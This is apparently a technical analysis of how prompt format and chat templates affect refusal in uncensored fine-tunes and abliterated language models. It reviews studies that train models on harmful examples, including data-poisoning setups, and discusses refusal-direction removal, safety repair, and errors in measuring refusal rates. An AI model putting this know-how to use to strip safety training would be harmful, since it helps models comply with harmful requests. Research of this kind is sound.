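Projecting out a direction removes it at every token position under every format, but fine-tuning offers no such guarantee. The maker of an uncensored fine-tune collects requests with compliant answers, renders them with some template T, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −average of log p(answer | T(request))

where p is the probability the model gives the answer after reading the rendered prompt. Only T appears in the formula. Training rewards compliance in that format and puts no direct pressure on what the model does with the same request in another one. Some of the change usually carries over, because the same weights process every format, but how much is a matter for experiment.

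*Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, describes two ways a model can reduce its training loss. It can change its behavior in general, or it can learn behavior tied to features of the training examples, such as a code template. One model trained on data that included 10% insecure code showed no misalignment in a standard evaluation, but showed some when the prompt contained coding cues. Misalignment is different from refusal, but an uncensored fine-tune could learn in the same two ways. It might become more compliant in general, or it might become more compliant mainly when the prompt looks like its training data and still refuse elsewhere as it did before.

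Early work on removing refusal by fine-tuning did little to distinguish the two kinds of learning, because effectiveness in one format is compatible with either. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) used a single prompt format with a neutral system message unless otherwise stated. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on harmful instructions, with answers written by a more compliant model, and confirmed that this was very effective at disabling refusal.

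### Harmful training in one format, testing in another

In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models to comply with harmful requests and then tried to restore their refusals. To simulate a supplier who hides harmful examples in useful data, they mixed 1,500 harmful examples with data for an ordinary task, such as writing SQL database queries. They stored all requests and answers without formatting, which let them choose a separate format for the harmful training, the repair and the test. The options were the official chat template, a minimal format and the attacker's own custom format. They used an AI judge to measure how many of 700 new harmful requests each model answered harmfully.

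Their repair method trains the compromised model to match the next-token probabilities of two fixed models. The target is the original model on harmful requests and the pre-repair compromised model on SQL tasks. The table gives their results for Llama-2 7B, with SQL as the ordinary task.

| Format of harmful training | Format of repair | ASR in minimal format | ASR in official template |
|---|---|---|---|
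| No harmful training | No repair | 18.6% | 1.7% |
| Minimal | No repair | 62.7% | 26.6% |
| Minimal | Minimal | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Official | No repair | not reported | 62.1% |
| Official | Official | 19.7% | 2.4% |
| Official | Minimal | 28.3% | 35.6% |

The original Llama-2 was already less safe in the minimal format, with an ASR of 18.6% against 1.7% in the official template. Harmful training in the minimal format raised the ASR by 44 points in that format and by 25 points in the official template, so the removal of refusal carried over only in part. A maker who trained and tested in the minimal format would report an ASR of 62.7%, while users of the official template would get 26.6%. With 700 requests, this 36-point gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the result comes from one model.

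The same model solved 60.3% of the SQL tasks in the minimal format and 60.0% in the official template, up from zero in both before training. The fine-tune's SQL skill therefore carried over to the official template even though its new compliance didn't, probably because Llama-2 had a strong tendency to refuse under that template and no competing tendency for SQL.

The rows that include a repair step measure how well safety was restored. They bear on refusal removal only by showing that trained refusal behaviour can depend on format. When the harmful training and the repair both used the minimal format, the ASR returned almost to its original level in both formats. When the harmful training used the official template and the repair used the minimal format, the ASR in the official template was still 35.6%. Increasing the repair data from 1,500 to 6,500 examples lowered it only to 26.0%, while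 6,500 repair examples in the official template left an ASR of 1.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that more data can't close this gap, but this goes a little beyond the evidence, since the ASR was still falling at the largest amount they tried.

They also tested the model with the official template in both stages, and found that its ASR "rebounds" from 2.4% to 19.7% in the minimal format. They take this as a sign that the repair holds only under some prompts. But the original model already had a gap between formats, and its ASR in the minimal format was 18.6%, so the repair brought it back to within about a point of its starting level. Their criticism better fits another repair method, which weights tokens differently during fine-tuning to extend safety beyond the first few tokens of a reply. That method lowered the ASR to 6.3% in the official template but left it at 36.4% in the minimal one,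 almost 18 points above the original.

For Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, Guo and colleagues always tested the repaired model in the format used to repair it. The next table shows these results after harmful training in the official template.

| Model | Original, official template | After harmful training, official template | Repaired and tested in official template | Original, minimal format | Repaired and tested in minimal format |
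|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

The repair worked well in the official template in all three models. In the minimal format, it left ASR somewhat above its original level in Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and below it in Qwen2.5. Results for the unrepaired Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 cover only the format used in their harmful training, so they don't show whether the removal of refusal transfers to another format as incompletely as it does in Llama-2.

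A high ASR in the custom format can be largely due to the prompt rather than the training. The original Gemma-2 already had an ASR of 49.9% in that format, and harmful training in the format raised it by only 13 points, to 63.1%. In Llama-2, the training raised the ASR by 64 points, from 0.9%.

### Harmless training also depends on format

The idea that safety depends on matching formats predates this study. Fine-tuning can make chat models refuse less often even when the new training data is harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined how this loss varies with the template. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on school mathematics problems in five formats and tested each version in all five. The table shows the three formats that use Llama-2's instruction markers. Each fine-tuned figure is an average over three training runs, and the test set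 is 400 harmful requests chosen from categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail.

| Training format | ASR, markers only | ASR, markers and Alpaca wording | ASR, markers and safety message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Markers only | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Markers and Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Markers and safety message | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

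(Alpaca is an instruction dataset with its own standard wording around each request. The safety message is Llama-2's default system message.)

The safest comparisons in this table are within a column, where the test format is fixed. In all three columns, the model trained in that format has the highest ASR. Comparisons across a row mix the effect of training with the effect of the format itself. For example, the model trained with markers only had a higher ASR with the Alpaca wording (20.5%) than in its own format (11.0%), so a model doesn't always comply most in the format it was trained on.

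The last column shows that training on mathematics with the safety message present raised the ASR under that message from zero to 18.1%, while training without it left the ASR at about 1%. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety message and adding one at deployment. By the same logic, an uncensored fine-tune whose training data contained no safety message might appear thoroughly uncensored when tested without one, but refuse when one is added. This may not happen after training on harmful examples, which weakens refusal much more.

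The pattern was less consistent in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the test prompt had no safety message, the version trained with a safety message had an ASR of 36.3%, compared with 22.8% for the version trained in the same format as the test and 27.3% for the original. Results also depended on the test requests. The Llama-2 version trained and tested with only the markers had an ASR of 11.0% in the table but 0.3% on AdvBench, so a maker who used AdvBench alone would have seen almost no loss of safety.

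Budathoki and colleagues also varied the training format. They distilled a larger model into each small chat model twice, using the same harmless instructions, once in the official chat template and once with plain instruction labels. They then tested both versions in both formats. The table shows the change in ASR from the original model in the same test format on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request.

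| Model | Trained official, tested official | Trained official, tested plain | Trained plain, tested official | Trained plain, tested plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.1 | +19.2 | +0.6 | +15.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +35.3 | +51.6 | +3.1 | +21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +4.7 | +9.2 | −1.4 | +12.7 |

Training with plain labels hardly changed the ASR in the official template, but raised it by 13 to 21 points when the models were tested with plain labels. Testing only in the official template would therefore have made their refusals seem intact. Training in the official template weakened refusal in both formats. In Llama and Gemma, it even weakened refusal under plain labels more than training with plain labels did, so refusal does not always suffer most when the training and test formats match.

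The HarmBench results were less consistent. The ASR of the Llama version trained with plain labels rose by 17.6 points in the official template, which seems to contradict the table. But when Budathoki and colleagues repeated the distillation with two other training objectives, its ASR was about 12.5%, almost the same as the original model's 12.2%. The larger rise is probably specific to one training objective or one run.

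The internal measurements agree with the results in the official template. Budathoki and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each original and distilled model using the official template. The cosine similarity between the distilled and original models' directions was 0.97 to 0.99 after training with plain labels, and 0.53 to 0.75 after training in the official template. A researcher who looked only at these directions might conclude that training with plain labels had not affected refusal, even though the ASR under plain labels had risen considerably. Like a refusal rate, a refusal direction measured under one template can miss changes that appear under another.

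They also mixed the two formats during training. Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR in the official template was 19.2% after training only with plain labels, 38.9% when half of the examples used the official template, and 51.4% when all of them did. The half-and-half mix produced about 60% of the full increase, so a maker who uses the official template for even a moderate share of examples may get much of the effect in that template.

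Budathoki and colleagues found a large increase in Gemma's ASR only when both the student and its teacher used the official template. When only the student used it, ASR was 18.3%, slightly lower than when neither did. These results support a narrower claim than their view that the student's own template, rather than its teacher's, is the main cause of the damage.

These results are only a rough guide to uncensored fine-tunes. The loss of refusal was a side effect, and most of the models still did not comply in most cases. Makers of uncensored models choose data to produce compliance, and its effect could outweigh the differences between formats. Still, Guo and colleagues did use harmful data, and training in the minimal format again preserved much of Llama-2's safety under the official template. It is reasonable to expect that a fine-tune trained in its parent model's official template will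 be less restricted in other formats too, while one trained in a different format may still refuse under the official template.

### Reports from users of published fine-tunes

The refusal that Byerose posted came from Lexi Uncensored V2, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its maker, Orenguteng, blamed low quantization, a wrong template or missing system tokens, all of which are plausible. The model card, *Llama 3.1 8B Lexi Uncensored V2*, tells users to apply the official Llama 3.1 template and to keep the system tokens even when the system message is empty. It also acknowledges that a heavily quantized version sometimes refuses, and suggests that quantization may undo part of the fine-tuning.

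If Orenguteng trained the model with system tokens always present, then a prompt without them is unlike the training data and old refusals might return, which would be the same format dependence seen in the experiments above. Byerose gave the system message as "You are a helpful assistant.", which suggests that a system message was in use but doesn't show the rendered prompt or the precision of the weights. Another participant blamed the word "helpful", a fourth possible cause. Nobody changed one of these things while keeping the others fixed, so the thread doesn't show which of them explains the refusals.

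More simply, the model may refuse some prompts even with the right template. *Llama 3.1 8B Lexi Uncensored V2 Heretic*, a summary of a further abliterated version by the hosting company Featherless, reports that Lexi V2 refused 35 of 100 test prompts before that edit and 2 of 100 after it. If the earlier rate is typical, users should often see refusals with nothing wrong in their settings. Even if a wrong template made the model refuse every time, a single refusal would be at most about three times (1 ÷ 0.35) as likely with the wrong template as with the right one, which is weak evidence for a template fault. Several refusals that disappeared when the user corrected only the template would be much stronger evidence.

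A complaint about one of Hartford's Dolphin models has similar gaps. In *Not Unmoderated*, chatboo found that a copy stored at 8 bits per weight and a copy from another uploader both refused a request. The official Dolphin package for Ollama, a program for running models at home, complied with it. Eight bits is fairly high precision, and Orenguteng recommends it for Lexi, so heavy quantization is a less convincing explanation here. The packages' templates might have differed, but so might their model versions or sampling settings, and chatboo reports no further comparison.

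This kind of packaging affects many people. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models and found that 30% of them run on Dolphin models, mainly because these are easy to install through Ollama. Developers who install a model with one command may never look at its template.

Dolphin would suit a controlled test because its training format can differ from the format associated with its parent. The training configuration of *dolphin 2.9.1 llama 3 8b* specifies ChatML, while Meta's own Llama 3 chat models use the Llama 3 template. Yet nobody appears to have published refusal rates for a named uncensored fine-tune under both its training format and its parent's official format. The closest report is a complaint about output quality, *GGUF Models struggle with ChatML format in LMStudio for me*, in which a user got random nonsense from a Dolphin model in ChatML and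 normal text in the Llama 3 format. A reply recommended the Llama 3 template while the problem was under investigation. The cause was probably a rendering fault rather than anything the model learned, but the case shows how a user can leave the recommended format just to get readable answers.

The choice of parent model would matter in such a test. Lexi began as a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse, so an unfamiliar prompt format could bring back that behaviour. Hartford, in *Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b*, describes a model built on a pretrained-only release with filtered data and ChatML, so it has no earlier chat training to revert to. If it refused more often in Mistral's official format than in ChatML, there would have to be another cause, perhaps refusals learned during pretraining or refusals the filter missed.

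## Measurement errors that look like template effects

If refusals disappear after a user corrects a template, the template is a reasonable explanation only if nothing else changed. To measure a refusal rate, software renders the prompt, a particular set of weights generates tokens, software decodes them into text, and a judge or keyword search classifies the text as a refusal or not. A fault at any of these steps can change the measured rate even if the model refuses just as readily as before.

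### Faults in the rendered prompt

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found a template fault while testing whether abliteration changes how models make decisions under uncertainty. The original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, making 21,600 predictions in all. The abliterated versions predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. No model refused the task, so the study can't show how a template fault changes refusal, but it shows that one can occur in a careful comparison.

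The abliterated Gemma came with an older chat template than the original Gemma. When a message's content arrived as a structured list instead of plain text, the older template put the system message inside list brackets and wrote its line breaks as codes. The original model received the same message intact. Fafuła found the problem by auditing the rendered prompts, discarded the run, and repeated it with the same weights and the original's template. The gap in optimism was larger in the second run, so the template error may have hidden part of the effect. A refusal test on the same two downloads would have compared edited weights given a garbled system message with original weights given an intact one.

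The chat template in an edited copy can also go out of date after upload. A commit history on a page from the security company Palo Alto Networks shows that Google changed the chat template of a Gemma 4 model on April 28 and May 18, 2026, after releasing the model on April 2. Anyone who abliterated and republished the model before those dates would have included a template that Google later replaced.

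Different template files can produce the same prompt. The abliterated Qwen's template had different code from the original's but rendered the same text, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases Fafuła compared. Matching counts alone would be weak evidence, because two different prompts can have the same length. Comparing the token ids, the numbers that stand for individual tokens, is safer.

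Token ids also reveal duplicated start tokens. Many models expect one special token at the start of the prompt. According to chat-bricks' *Verification & correctness*, a documentation page for a chat template library, Llama-style templates already include this token in the rendered text. If the tester tokenizes that text with automatic start tokens switched on, the software adds a second one. Most Qwen templates contain no start token and Qwen's software adds none, so the same code works for them. Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens can hurt performance, though neither source measures their effect on refusal.

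This fault is especially awkward when comparing Llama's official template with raw completion. Adding start tokens automatically gives the raw request the one it needs, but gives the templated prompt a second because the template already includes one. Turning the automatic tokens off corrects the templated prompt but leaves the raw request with none. A tester who uses the same setting for both formats will therefore always get one of them wrong, and may attribute the resulting difference to the template.

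A response prefix is text that the template or testing software places at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue. The empty reasoning passage in Qwen3's template is one example. Heretic also looks for a prefix automatically. If the template opens a reasoning passage, Heretic closes it. Otherwise, it supplies any opening words shared by all of the model's responses to a set of sample prompts. In Young's study, Heretic found a prefix only for Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, whose templates open a reasoning passage. The refusal counts that guided the edits to these two models therefore came from answers without reasoning.

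A prefix containing ordinary words could distort the measurement more, because the start of an answer strongly influences the rest. An apology would favor refusal, and an expression of willingness would favor compliance. The model may also react to the prefix itself. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models sometimes disavow text that someone else placed in their turn, depending partly on hidden formatting details. That finding doesn't come from abliterated models, but it is a good reason to treat any prefix as part of the format under test.

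### Faults and differences in the weights

Before the main study, Fafuła ran a pilot in which different software had quantized the original and abliterated models. The pilot suggested that abliteration made the model express less doubt. With unquantized weights, the effect reversed, and the abliterated Gemma reported low confidence in 30% of predictions, compared with 16% for the original. The pilot also had a patched chat template and other differences, so its misleading result can't be attributed to quantization alone. Fafuła concludes that such faults are the rule in studies of community models, but two faults in one project are weak evidence for that. Still, the reversal shows that an edited model and its original need the same quantization to be compared.

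Abliterlitics found a less visible problem with the two adapters for Gemma 4 12B. Their maker had also published merged versions, made by adding each adapter's small changes to the original weights, but rounding erased most of those changes. The merged files used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, for instance, it can store only multiples of 1/128, which are about 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.0008 to a weight of 1.5 still gives 1.5. The adapters' changes were typically about a tenth of the gap between neighboring values, as in this example.

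This could make a large difference for the stronger of the two adapters, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.5% when loaded separately at higher precision, against 21.0% for the original model. Abliterlitics concludes that the merged files would behave almost like the original. Someone who downloaded a merged file and saw refusals might reasonably suspect the template, when the file contained little of the edit.

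Abliterlitics inferred this from the weights and did not run the harmful requests on the merged files. The inference is plausible but may go slightly too far. Some effect on refusal could have survived, because 63% of the remaining change in one file and 77% in the other, by a standard measure of size, still had the simple structure expected of these adapters.

Loading an adapter separately avoids the rounding but creates other risks. Abliterlitics found that its server software kept only the last adapter, without warning, when the loading option was repeated. Its test script also failed at first to specify a model, which could send requests to the wrong one on a server hosting several. Either problem could lead a tester to record the original model's refusals as the adapter's.

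Even rebuilding an edit from its saved settings can change it. Young had to refit the Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) edits before release. Four edits refitted on a different graphics processor from the one used in the search differed from the versions the search had selected by 5 to 9 keyword refusals per 100 prompts, while four refitted on the same machine differed by at most 2.

Sometimes the model's architecture makes the edit incomplete. The earlier argument that projection removes the refusal direction under every format assumed that each layer adds its edited output directly to the residual stream. The Gemma and OLMo models in Young's study first multiply each number in that output by its own learned factor. With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) as before, an edited output of (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r̂. If the factors are 1 and 2, the stream receives (0.8, −1.2), whose component along r̂ is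 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48, so the scaling has partly restored the direction.

Young corrected a direction-based method that had not fully removed the refusal direction from four models. Residual refusal then fell in all four, by 3.1 to 19.9 points. The largest drop was in Gemma 4 31B, but the corrected edit also lowered that model's average benchmark performance by 21.4 points, so it may have removed more refusal partly because it was harsher. Still, incomplete removal could cause refusals under any template in the uncorrected models.

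### How much refusal varies without a change of settings

Young's main study tested whether refusal has become harder to remove from newer models. Young edited an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, then used WildGuard to compare their refusals on the 972 held-out prompts. Young ran each model with its own chat template, the same neutral system message and reasoning off, always taking the most probable next token. The table shows how many points higher or lower the newer model's refusal rate was in each pair.

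| Older and newer model | Originals | Direction-based edits, average | ARA edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer model's residual refusal ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. The original OLMo models refused almost equally often, so that pair is the best evidence that removal became harder. The ARA result for the Gemma pair strongly suggests the opposite. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance in the search for each edit.

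The difference in refusal between models also depended on the choice of harmful prompts. In the Gemma pair, direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer model on 200 requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less on the 772 prompts from public test sets. A tester who tries one template on code requests and another on a public set could therefore mistake a large difference between the prompt sets for a template effect.

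Young used the same settings for every model, but the rendered prompts had to differ. Gemma 2 has no system role, so Young put the system message in the user's turn, while Gemma 4 received it as a system message. Qwen3.8's template needed a closed reasoning passage, which Qwen2.5's did not. Each comparison between an older and a newer model therefore changes both the weights and the template. Part of what looks like a change in the model could be an effect of the template, and Young's design can't separate the two.

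### Keyword counts and late refusals

Keyword scoring is the way to measure refusal that takes the least computation. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), a study of four refusal-removal tools, describes software that converts each response to lower case, strips out formatting and searches for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "unethical". This method can count a helpful answer that includes a warning as a refusal, and it misses refusals that use other words.

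Heretic searches for 33 such phrases in the first 100 tokens. In the 2026 study, Young compared this count with WildGuard's labels for the same responses from 42 edited models. Averaged across models, the two refusal rates differed by half a point, but for individual models they differed by a mean of 7 points, with the keyword count sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

The average is close only because two large errors cancel out. About half of the responses ended naturally, and the other half reached the 512-token limit.

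| Responses from edited models | WildGuard refusal rate | Keywords in first 100 tokens | Keywords in full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended naturally (20,011) | 52.4% | 42.1% | 51.2% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens (20,813) | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| All (40,824) | 31.5% | 32.0% | 39.9% |

Among responses that ended naturally, searching the first 100 tokens found about 10 points fewer refusals than WildGuard. Searching the full response nearly eliminated the difference, which suggests that many of these models restated the request or began a discussion before declining. A tester who reads only the opening would miss these refusals.

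Among responses that were cut off, keyword matching counted more refusals than WildGuard did, and the gap grew when it searched further into each response. These long answers often attempt the request but include warnings or disclaimers. A longer search window catches more late refusals but also counts more disclaimers as refusals, so no window length fixes both errors.

A new template could upset this balance just by making answers longer. Suppose it moves 20 of every 100 responses from the first row of the table to the second, and the error in each row stays the same. The 100-token count would then rise by about 4 points relative to WildGuard's, even if the model refused no more often.

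Two methods can also produce similar refusal rates while disagreeing about individual responses. When applied to full responses, keyword matching and WildGuard disagreed on 8% of responses from original models and 28% of those from edited models. The disagreements partly cancelled out, so the overall refusal rates for edited models differed by only 8.4 percentage points. Keyword matching may therefore work tolerably well on an original model but much less well on its edited version.

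The problem was worse for eight abliterated models published by others. Matching keywords in the full responses gave an average refusal rate of 22.9%, while WildGuard gave 6.4%. When Abliterlitics compared keyword matching with its own judge, keywords understated one edited model's compliance by 13.3 points and overstated another's by 8.0. The overcounts were larger when thinking was on.

The maker of one published Qwen3.8-27B edit reported no refusals in 100 prompts on the model card, while WildGuard classified 26.4% of the edit's responses to Young's held-out prompts as refusals. The prompts and scoring both differed, so the gap could have arisen without any template effect. Young's own ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B had a lower refusal rate in the held-out test, at 40.4%, than on 100 development prompts, where keyword matching counted 63 refusals. Both tests of the ARA edit used the same template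 and system message.

WildGuard also makes mistakes. Young cites an earlier comparison that measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and the best specially trained judges about 0.81. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on the edited models in Young's study, although a second AI judge agreed with it fairly closely on those models (kappa 0.82). Two judges can make the same mistakes, so human labels for a sample of responses, especially those where the judges disagree, would be better evidence.

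### Deflections, empty answers and truncation

Abliterlitics told its judge to count deflections as refusals, meaning answers that discuss the topic of a request without providing what the user asked for. It also counted responses in which the model kept trying to recall a text but never produced it. This may explain why the original Gemma 4 12B complied with 56 of 100 requests for copyrighted material, while several abliterated versions complied with far fewer, in one case only 24. The abliterated models may have tried to recite the texts and failed, which the judge would have recorded as refusal. Abliteration probably didn't make them more likely to refuse these requests.

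Young's procedure treats a deflection as compliance if WildGuard doesn't label it a refusal, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a model provides harmful content. In the four main pairs, WildGuard found no refusal in 67.7% of the edited models' responses. HarmBench's classifier judged about three-quarters of those harmful, or 51% of all responses. WildGuard's separate label for harmful content gave about 38%. The same responses could therefore yield an ASR of 68%, 51% or 38%, depending on the definition. Young's 2025 paper used the definition that gives the highest figure, subtracting the refusal rate from 100%. Comparing a 68% from one template with a 38% from another would suggest a 30-point effect even if the template made no difference.

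Empty responses can cause similar errors. When Abliterlitics first ran its mathematics test on the original Gemma 4 12B, 92% of the responses were empty. The worked examples in the prompt had made the model loop, and a stop string, which tells the software to end the response, had cut its reasoning short. Removing both reduced the rate to 7.6%. Heretic counts empty responses as refusals during its search, so the same fault in a refusal test would produce a refusal rate of at least 92% there. Young's final classification would label those responses as degenerate rather than as refusals.

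In Abliterlitics' main HarmBench test, most empty answers probably occurred because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning. The original model left 58 answers empty and hit the 8,096-token limit 58 times. One abliterated version left 126 empty and hit the limit 131 times. A template that encourages longer reasoning could produce more empty answers without making the model more likely to refuse.

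Shorter token limits can affect edited models much more than their originals, because a full answer is usually longer than a refusal. In Young's study, 11% to 35% of each original model's responses to harmful prompts reached the 512-token limit, compared with 18% to 88% for the edited models. Young then had the judges score only the first 256 tokens of every response. WildGuard's average refusal rate for edited models rose only from 31.5% to 32.1%, but the HarmBench classifier's compliance rate fell by up to 9.3 percentage points for individual models. So the token limit seems to matter more for an ASR than for a refusal rate judged by WildGuard.

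Cutting the text again before judging it can introduce another error. Abliterlitics' export tool initially kept only the first 3,000 characters of reasoning, although full passages ran from about 8,000 to 46,000 characters. Automatic checks for gibberish can also produce false positives. Young's first check flagged 162 responses for long runs of a repeated character, but closer inspection cleared 119 of them, mainly because they were coherent code containing long numbers or drawn borders.

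Young found that the software running Gemma 2 sometimes left a special character in place of a space when turning tokens back into text. A search for "I cannot" would miss a refusal if that character stood between the two words. Young corrected the output and repeated the affected evaluation.

### What to record

A tester can rule out many of these faults later, but only with the right records.

| Record | Detail needed |
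|---|---|
| Rendered prompt | The exact text for every request, including the system message and any response prefix |
| Token ids | The full sequence given to the model, including start tokens, and the sequence it generated |
| Template version | A copy or fingerprint of the template file, with the thinking setting and any default system message |
| Weights and precision | The exact files, the quantization method, and whether an adapter was merged or loaded separately |
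| Token limit | The maximum length, any stop strings, and why each response ended |
| Judge | Its exact version and instructions, how much text it read, and its rules for deflections and empty answers |

The full responses are also worth keeping. Young's stored responses made it possible to apply several judges to the same text and to test shorter excerpts without running the models again. But Young hadn't saved the token ids and had to tokenize the text again to reconstruct the first 100 tokens of each response.

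## What a test under one template can establish

Even a carefully recorded test covers only the formats that the tester ran. For example, the first release of the abliterated Gemma 4 12B on FriendliAI's site still refused with thinking on. Ollama's page for the model lists no refusals in 99 prompts. It probably describes the first release, because the change it reports in output probabilities is much smaller than the one listed for the retuned version. The count may well be right for the format tested, but it couldn't show what would happen under the other thinking setting.

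### Three claims of increasing strength

A maker who reports few refusals could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal fell on these prompts under this template | The edited model refuses less than the original on the same prompts in the same format | The fall disappears when someone repeats the test correctly |
| Refusal is low across a stated set of formats | A rate below a stated limit in every format on the list | A rate clearly above the limit in any of them |
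| The edit fully removed refusal | No finite number of tests | One confirmed refusal in any format |

A test under one template can show that refusal fell under that template, provided the tester also runs the original model. A claim about several templates requires a refusal rate for each and applies only to those templates.

Full removal of refusal means that the model never refuses a harmful request under any format, so a single refusal disproves it. Passing tests can't prove it, because nobody can try every possible request with every system message, role label and layout. Before counting a response as a refusal, the tester should inspect the rendered prompt, confirm that the right weights were loaded, and check that the response isn't just a complaint that the request makes no sense.

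Most edited models probably still refuse some prompts. The lowest residual refusal rate in Young's main comparison was 0.6%, or six refusals in 972 prompts, all under the model's own template. If a human reader agreed with the automatic judge about even one of those refusals, that edit would not count as full removal either. It could still meet a limit of 2%, so it is more useful to claim that refusal stays below a stated limit across a stated set of formats.

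Makers sometimes claim more than their test results support. On the model card for *Qwen3.8-27B-abliterated*, hotdogs states that the model will not refuse, but the card also lists 39 refusals in 100 harmful prompts. The original model refused 98, so the test supports the claim that refusal fell substantially but refutes the claim that it was fully removed.

### Separating the edit from the format

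Let R(w, t) be the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that weights w refuse under template t. The effect of an edit under that template is

effect(t) = R(original, t) − R(edited, t)

The following numbers are invented.

| Weights | Official template | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% |
| Edited | 10% | 25% |
| Effect of the edit | 80 points | 35 points |

Suppose a critic runs only the edited model, with plain labels, and compares its 25% with the 90% that the maker reported for the original. The difference of 65 points isn't the effect of the edit under either format. It mixes two effects:

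R(original, official) − R(edited, plain) = [R(original, official) − R(original, plain)] + [R(original, plain) − R(edited, plain)] = 30 + 35

The change of format accounts for 30 points of the drop in refusal, and the edit, measured under plain labels, accounts for the other 35. The same 65 points also equal the edit's 80-point effect under the official template minus the 15-point rise in the edited model's refusal when the format changes. Because plain labels lower refusal in the original model and raise it in the edited one, there is no single format effect to subtract. A tester needs the refusal rates of both models under both formats. The Llama-2 experiment with and without a system message had the same problem because the rate for the original model was missing.

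In this example, the effect of the edit differs by 45 points between formats. With 100 prompts for each rate, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points either way if the four rates are treated as independent, so a difference of 10 points would be too small to interpret.

The original model's rate can matter a great deal even when the edited model's hardly changes. In Hugging Face's *gemma 4 12B it abliterix*, a model card, the maker reports 99 refusals in 100 prompts before the edit and 26 after it. Abliterlitics tested the same edit on 400 other requests and counted 316 failures to comply before and 125 after. The edited model's rates are close, at 26% and 31%. The measured effects are 73 and 48 points, mostly because the original model scored 99% in one test and 79% in the other. The prompts and judges differed, so this isn't a template effect, but a template that changed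 the original model's refusals would distort the result in the same way. (The card gives the reduction as 73.7 percentage points. That figure is 73 divided by 99, the proportion of refusals removed.)

Percentage points and proportions can give different impressions of whether an edit carries over from one format to another. Suppose an edit cuts refusal from 80% to 8% in one format and from 20% to 2% in another. Refusal falls by 72 points in the first and 18 in the second, but the edit removes nine-tenths of the refusals in both. The choice of scale also mattered when Young compared older and newer models. After adjustment for the difference between the original models, percentage points and log-odds (another scale for comparing rates) disagreed about the direction of the effect in 3 of 21 cases. Young therefore also reported the share of the requests refused by the original model that the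 edited model still refused. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a study publishes the refusal rates before and after the edit in both formats, along with the result for each prompt.

### What a count of zero rules out

If a model's true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

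p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts, with no refusals | Upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 842 | 0.4% |

The last row matches dn2k's count for an edited Qwen3.8-27B. For more than about 30 prompts, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer.

These bounds allow only for chance in drawing the prompts. They assume that the prompts represent the requests of interest, that the judge catches every refusal, and that the format stays the same. The first two assumptions can easily fail. The published edit whose card reports no refusals in 100 prompts has a bound of 3.0%, but WildGuard classified 26.4% of its responses to Young's held-out prompts as refusals. Young also cites an informal report that Heretic's keyword search finds only about 48% of refusals. If so, finding none in 100 prompts is compatible with a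 true rate of up to 6.1%. According to the paper *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Feng and colleagues (2026) have worked out how to allow for an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

Counts above zero need a range too. The card by hotdogs reports 6 refusals in 20 prompts and 39 in 100 for the same weights. The 95% Wilson intervals, a standard range for a proportion, are about 15% to 52% and 30% to 49%. The results are compatible, but they are weak evidence that the tests agree, because the true rate in the larger test could be anywhere from about 15 points below to 27 points above the true rate in the smaller one. The larger test also used different prompts and a line break as a response prefix, so even a clear difference would have had several possible causes.

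### Testing two formats on the same prompts

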